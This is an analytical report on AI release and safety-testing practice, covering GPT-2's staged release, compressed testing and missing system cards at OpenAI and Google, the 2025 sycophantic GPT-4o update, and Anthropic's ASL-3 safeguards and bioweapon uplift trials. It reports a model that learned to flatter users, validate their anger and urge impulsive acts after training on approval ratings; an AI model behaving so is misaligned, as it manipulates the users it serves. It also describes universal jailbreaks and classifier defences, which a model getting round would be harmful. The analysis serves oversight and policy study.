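In February OpenAI had not announced these stages and had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review. It also began sharing the two largest versions with outside partners, an early form of limited access. By August four institutions had joined. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it, and the universities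 of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection.

Before the May release, OpenAI's staff considered how easy each size was to use, how much human work good output required, and how soon others would publish something similar. They judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, so publishing it would add little danger. Developers now call this marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools.

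### The danger of GPT-2 and the value of practice

OpenAI gave two reasons for holding back, one of which was about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI could imagine people using the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing. But OpenAI had little evidence of how likely any of this was. Clark later regretted that the team had run no experiment to support the claim about impersonation, though he thought a study comparing synthetic news with real news had helped.

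OpenAI's other reason would have applied even if GPT-2 was harmless. It expected safety concerns to grow, and thought AI researchers would eventually need norms for deciding what to publish, a question that biologists and security researchers had long debated. It called its decision "an experiment" and wasn't sure it was right. A developer that practises restraint on a weak model can learn how to share it with testers, what to measure and whether competitors will cooperate before it has a dangerous model, when mistakes would do more harm. Clark writes that the team looked at how ability rose with model size and foresaw the more capable models that anyone could build by scaling up GPT-2, which makes this an early argument from trajectory.

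If GPT-2 was harmless, OpenAI's warning about misuse was wrong, but holding the model back could still have been justified as practice if other developers learned from it or followed the example. By November, practice was the main reason for keeping to the schedule. Other organisations had released larger models since August, and OpenAI said it had continued its staged release to give later developers a complete test case. Much of the press remembered only the warning. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release? It's out now* (2019) on the day of the full release.

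### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) described a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the result applies to GPT-2 with a human editor.

Before the final release, Cornell researchers compared three sizes and found that the full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the half-size one. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish. The comparison was reasonable because the half-size model was already public, but OpenAI had itself made that model public in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one could reach a dangerous model through a series of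 steps that each look small.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and its detector gets 5% of each kind wrong. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts will be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones.

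Text from larger models was harder to detect, but training detectors on that text made them more accurate, which gave OpenAI a defensive reason to publish the full model.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had done so. When OpenAI looked for misuse, it found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing this and no real cases. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

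### The critics and the copies

Nolan reports that many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. The suspicion was understandable, since journalists had tried a model that most researchers could not. Others objected that a laboratory with "open" in its name was abandoning the norms of open science, under which outsiders can check a claim. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter, asked the company to publish the model. It compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which it argued had done society little harm because everyone knows about it. The Gradient also ran a reply by another writer, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

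The Photoshop comparison applies best to a reader deciding whether to trust one article. Public awareness is less help to a forum that receives thousands of plausible fake posts. Some critics also expressed uncertainty. Jeremy Howard argued for release a day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but wrote that he didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have published.

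The critics were right that others could copy the model. OpenAI had acknowledged this in February and hoped only to limit how many organisations would do it at first. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was one of those who tried. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800, and got most of his computing power free from Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

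Leahy talked to people about publishing his model and decided against it. OpenAI also helped him discover that the model was much weaker than GPT-2. On one dataset, its perplexity (lower is better) was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He explained in *Addendum* that even a weak model might give someone a shortcut to a stronger one, and that releasing his would undermine his message.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, according to Wikipedia's article on GPT-2. They had never worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and Google provided computing time worth about $50,000. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They argued that many others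 could also replicate the model, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. In 2023 people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Withholding the full model therefore gained OpenAI about six months before a public copy appeared. Other organisations had mostly cooperated until then. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and as of 20 August none had published a full-size version. Hugging Face and the Grover team had adopted staged releases of their own. Their cooperation is good evidence that a developer can set a precedent, but a single team that disagreed was enough to make a copy public. Clark suspects that OpenAI's secrecy led to more copies than an ordinary release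 would have, because people wanted to prove the company wrong.

### What the lack of recorded harm can show

At least three things could explain why OpenAI found so little misuse. GPT-2 may have been too weak to help anyone much. The delay may have worked by giving researchers and websites time to prepare. Or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing, because machine-written spam looks much like other spam.

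Finding no misuse is more reassuring if the monitoring was likely to catch it. In a hypothetical case, someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that people are misusing the model. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 9% if monitoring would reveal any misuse 90% of the time, but only to 44% if it would do so 20% of the time. OpenAI gave no estimate of this kind. Its monitoring was probably poor at spotting spam and better at spotting a large propaganda campaign, which would have had to reach many readers to do much harm.

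Later events help in choosing between the explanations. If only the delay had prevented a wave of abuse, the wave should have come after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. Clark said in 2024 that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than the team had feared. He added that OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled and well funded as itself, whereas much of the disruptive use came only after products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. The most likely explanation is therefore that GPT-2 was too weak for widespread abuse. The delay may also have done some good, but it allowed only modest preparations, including a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use on its own.

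OpenAI was wrong about the timing, but its decision may still have been reasonable given what it knew in February 2019. Outside researchers had to do without the larger versions for months, but OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so the delay did little enough damage that even a small chance of serious harm justified it. It is harder to argue that the delay could have prevented much harm, since students could build a copy. The cost of copying also kept falling. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. By then one programmer could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

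Any developer that delays a model will find it hard to prove afterwards that the delay was necessary, because an absence of misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that it was never needed. The developer can reduce this problem by predicting what misuse it expects, how much and by when, and by planting fake cases to test whether its monitors find them. OpenAI's list of misuses had no dates or quantities, so nobody could say when its warning had proved wrong.

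### How both sides have used the case

People who design release policies have tried to improve on OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access, since testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some still recommended staged release despite the dispute. She also described how it can fail, as when the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion offered a hosted version first and the weights leaked 12 days later.

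In March 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". The company said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which made practising on weak systems seem the only way to prepare. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release models and learn from how people used them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan reports that Brundage denied the decision had assumed a leap, and said that releasing GPT-2 in steps was entirely consistent with OpenAI's current approach.

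Clark's account supports Brundage about the leap, since the team was extrapolating from gains it had already seen between its own four models. Brundage is less convincing about the steps, because OpenAI adopted them only in May. Brundage's main worry was that OpenAI would come to dismiss concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if abilities grow exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm will respond too late.

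Clark, who had helped make the original decision, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks people can correctly foresee a misuse but have a poor record of judging when it will arrive and how bad it will be. He became wary of licences and pauses, and prefers measures that would help however AI develops, such as government monitoring of what AI can do. His doubts about forecasting apply less to a danger that testers have already demonstrated, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to whether Anthropic was right to withhold the far more capable Claude Mythos in 2026.

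By April 2025, OpenAI had also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation, the kind of harm it feared in 2019, as a critical risk in its safety framework, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

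## Shorter testing and missing reports at OpenAI and Google, 2024 to 2025

Unlike GPT-2, ChatGPT was a commercial product, which by 2024 OpenAI was selling to a mass market in competition with Google and others. OpenAI also gave testers much less time than it had a year earlier. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from journalists' anonymous sources and the companies' statements.

### From six months to a few days

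OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, which launched on 13 May 2024, testers did the evaluations of catastrophic risk in a single week, according to a July 2024 Washington Post story. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. This was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and many employees were dismayed at how the testing went, although they had expected the model to pass.

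A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible plan, because a bad result would change which model OpenAI launched without threatening the date. But it could only work if a week of testing was likely to reveal a problem, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The team member conceded that this was "not the best way to do it".

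The single week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes the work of more than 100 outside red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. They tested successive versions from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing until about six weeks after it. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, nearly three months after the public got the model.

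In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources were staff or outside testers, and that testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some testers had more time. METR spent three weeks on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released that month, according to the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

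OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Automation can explain part of the change. Suppose a developer automates 80% of a 26-week testing programme and runs that part ten times faster. The programme still takes about seven weeks, because the remaining 20% takes about five. To finish in one week, the developer must either hire enough people to do the remaining work in parallel or leave some of it out.

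OpenAI seems to have left out some testing. It had committed to specialised tests for misuse, which can involve retraining a model on custom data to see how much it could help with a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, included a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such retraining and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

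A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, instead of the version it releases. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may often be true, but a developer needs some evidence each time, because late training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

### Missing and late reports

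Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card, Google's name for a system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that Google had promised to report on its models' abilities and risks at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

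Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suspected that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or was now withholding the results until a model left its "preview" stage (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Bankston worried that this might leave out versions retrained for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

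On 28 April Google added a statement to the card that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But Google has also said that it gave the institute the model only after the March release.

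The pledges, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline for a report, which gives Google a fair defence against part of the charge. Its refusal that spring to tell journalists whether any government had tested the model is harder to defend, because at Seoul it had promised to explain how outside bodies take part in assessing its risks. The "preview" label doesn't excuse the delay either, since the danger from a model depends on who can use it and what they can do with it. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Outsiders had particular reason to want the test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it crossed Google's early-warning level for cyberattacks.

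OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. That argument is reasonable if OpenAI has tested a stronger model thoroughly and the new one is weaker at everything dangerous. But a model that scores lower on many benchmarks can still be better at a particular dangerous task. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks below the level at which OpenAI would withhold it. Kahn and Nolan noted that, without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A weaker model may also be easier to trick into answering a dangerous request, which a comparison of abilities wouldn't reveal.

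OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after release, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 as thin as Google's. A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company was careless or was careful and slow to publish.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the faulty model passed the company's review.

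During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a chat model's answers with a set of reward signals. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings tend to favour answers that agree with them.

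Before the launch, the model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had been studying emotional reliance on models, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

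Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, thought this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their more specific concerns were about its tone and style, and they didn't name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to launch a model that had good numbers but made a few testers uneasy. It launched the model because users had reacted well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

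The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery would improve its results. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it ran the model on its own servers, but it couldn't undo decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

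OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, said it would give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some users. OpenAI had expected this update to be minor and hadn't announced it in advance. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

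Running the same tests for longer would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI had no test for the fault and didn't let the testers who sensed it stop the launch. Its framework for severe harm wouldn't have helped either, since it covers dangers such as biological weapons. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method better suited to faults of this kind. Before release, OpenAI takes 1.3 million anonymised conversations from real use, replays them with the new model and looks for changes in behaviour, according to ngloverr, in *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*. But OpenAI wrote a month later that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance, so a developer also needs monitoring and a way to stop a model or return to an earlier one.

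### When a new model needs less testing

Developers now release too many versions to give each one months of scrutiny, and repeating every test on a nearly unchanged model would tell them little. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't cover. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as an older model if the company lets customers retrain it, publishes its weights or adds major features. But OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a retrained or compressed version of a model below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

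A developer has to test an update to know whether it has brought an unexpected gain in capability. A sensible compromise is to run the quick automated tests on every version and save the slow ones for versions that score higher, use a new training method or reach new users. The developer should also check behaviour separately, because the sycophantic GPT-4o differed from its predecessor mainly in manner.

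Small steps can also add up, as they did in GPT-2's staged release, if the developer compares each version only with the one before. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Suppose a company exempts any update that improves a dangerous ability by less than 10%. Five updates of 8% each would all be exempt, but together they would raise the ability by 47%. If the company instead compared each version with the last one it had fully tested, the second update would exceed the limit, with a total increase of almost 17%.

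### The clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements in any of the three tracked areas if a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

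The clause is based on marginal risk. If terrorists can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may inconvenience its honest users and protect few people. The weakness is that each company can use another's model to justify weakening its own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

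The condition about overall risk can limit OpenAI much more than the requirement to stay more protective than its rivals. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. The requirement to stay more protective would let OpenAI fall to 61%. But an attacker can try both models, and if their safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one model helps would rise from about 41% to 63%. It would be hard to call that increase insignificant, so an honest application of the clause would allow a much smaller reduction. However, OpenAI's leadership makes that judgement, and the clause doesn't explain what happens if the rival later withdraws its model. OpenAI must announce any change, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

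### What the EU and California require

In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must base each decision to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

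The Code's approach to testing resembles the compromise described above. Companies run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they define in advance using measures such as time, computing power or stage of development. They fully assess the model before putting it on the market, but needn't repeat earlier work that still fits the risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

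A company can also avoid some duties by showing that a new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's requirements. It then doesn't need independent outside evaluators, which the Code otherwise requires unless the company can't find a qualified one. To judge similarity, the company compares benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture, and it usually has enough information to do this only for its own models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The company also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for a model that is similarly safe or safer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI made a similar kind of argument about GPT-4.1, but under the Code a company has to demonstrate the similarity. An update like the sycophantic GPT-4o might still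 pass this test, because it could have the same architecture and good benchmark scores.

The Code includes a version of the argument from trajectory. It divides risks into tiers, and a company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would need, so it can't leave all the planning until a model arrives. When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that also allows for people getting around the safeguards. The company decides how large this margin is.

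California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals more directly with missing reports. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can't exempt a model on the grounds that it sells a better one. A three-week delay like Google's would now be hard to defend. But SB 53 sets no minimum testing period, so a company could test a model for only a week and still comply by publishing its report on time.

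### Testing times in 2026

The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for outside evaluations, for most risks and methods. The blogger miclchen's list shows how far recent practice has fallen short of that. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, and many companies never disclose how long testers had, so it may not be typical of the industry. The list also leaves out the companies' own tests.

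| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
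| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The table shows no steady decline in testing time. OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. Testing periods for Claude were also short, even though Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution. Better access can partly make up for less time. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions with fewer safeguards, so they didn't have to spend their first days getting past refusals.

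But the two most recent periods are among the shorter ones, and some questions take more than a week to answer no matter how good the access is. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments.

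## Anthropic applies stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4, with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. It applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not confirmed that capability. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called this the first real test of the company's responsible scaling policy, which dates from 2023.

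### ASL-2 and ASL-3

The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level had a deployment standard to stop users from misusing the model and a security standard to stop thieves from taking its weights. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives both standards in full.

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
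| Deployment | A usage policy and model card, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of abuse, and a way to report flaws | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, with several layers of defence, expert attacks to test them, monitoring and fast repairs |
| Security | Likely to stop most opportunistic attackers | Strong protection against most attempts to steal the weights, including by organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies |

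ASL-3 security doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, because the company reasoned that a model at this level would add little to what such states can already do. The standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. These employees are best placed to steal a model, and the reason for excluding states doesn't apply to an employee who steals the weights for someone else.

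The main protection Anthropic added for deployment was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into prohibited, sensitive but permissible, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and used them to train separate language models, which monitor users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and can block them. At first the filters covered only biological weapons.

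Anthropic designed the protections mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Making a weapon takes a long time and raises many problems, so an attacker who gets one forbidden answer has gained little. For the same reason, Anthropic didn't try to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards, and the company pays outsiders who report serious jailbreaks. It aims to fix each jailbreak within days or weeks by generating many variations of the attack and training a filter on them. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

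Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a new requirement that employees get a second person's approval before accessing the weights. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives the security team far longer to notice a theft. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and had not yet set them that low.

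### Why Anthropic did not wait for proof

Anthropic began preparing before it had tested Opus 4. It had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2, but that model had improved on some of the relevant tests. Anthropic expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon, so it decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice running them. Because it had already decided to use them, an unclear test result didn't have to delay the launch.

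The results were unclear. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic said that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, and the company was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model.

Anthropic's policy required the stronger standard unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The developer therefore had to show that a model was safe enough for lighter protections, and had to apply the stronger ones while this was uncertain. Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a voluntary step, but once it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, the policy required it to either apply ASL-3 or delay the model. It could still remove the protections later if further tests showed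 that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The company did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under ASL-2.

### The trial on planning a weapon

In the system card for the two models, Anthropic separates tests that can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold from tests that can show it has. The second kind is harder to run because it usually requires an uplift trial. Anthropic uses the internet as the baseline for these trials because it is the alternative people can reach most easily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July, and only Anthropic had such a trial.

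In this trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
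| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8 times or less, and significantly higher if uplift was at least five times. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, so the higher scores don't mean that anyone produced a workable plan.

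Anthropic was right not to rely on the gap between 2.53 and 2.8, because the true uplift could plausibly be 2.8 or higher. The company doesn't say what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations among participants and each group had nine people, the true uplift could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 3.6 times. If they describe the uncertainty in each average, the range is wider.

The trial could never have reached the upper line of fivefold uplift. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have raised the score only fourfold. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. On these measures, the trial could provide evidence that a model was safe or leave the question open, but it couldn't show that a model was dangerous.

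The other tests gave mixed results. In two long virology exercises, a score below 50% would have ruled out that a model had crossed the threshold, and a score above 80% would have counted as evidence that it had. Taking five attempts into account, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its cutoff.

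Some tests were no longer informative. Experts average 22.1% on a widely used virology test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored higher. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision and found that most published multiple-choice biorisk tests had quickly become too easy. An easy test can't rule out dangerous capabilities in a strong model, so a developer that follows Anthropic's rule will apply heavy safeguards more often unless it keeps building harder tests.

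The rule also leaves room for judgement. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology exercises, in the range that required more evaluation. The planning trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, citing the evidence as a whole, including expert testers who found it similar to the previous model. That may well have been correct, but someone who distrusted the company could reasonably have asked for another trial of the final version.

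### OpenAI makes the same choice

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

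Part of OpenAI's reasoning was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. Each recent gain looked minor, but OpenAI believed that several together could push a model over the threshold.

OpenAI's evidence was as mixed as Anthropic's. The agent did no better than earlier models on troubleshooting virology experiments. But when SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills and judgement. They also thought some of its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. They were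 most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added systems that flag suspicious ones for expert review. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee said publicly that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary classification. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on catastrophic weapons, praised the approach as good industry practice.

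### What the safeguards cost

At launch, Anthropic said only that its filters added "moderate" computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier research version, which covered chemical weapons, increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

That average doesn't show how the extra refusals are distributed among users. If 2% of conversations touch on the filtered subject and all the extra refusals fall on them, the filter would block 19% of those conversations. This would be a serious nuisance to a working scientist, even though most users would never notice. Exemptions for vetted users reduce the problem, but a student or a small company may struggle to get one.

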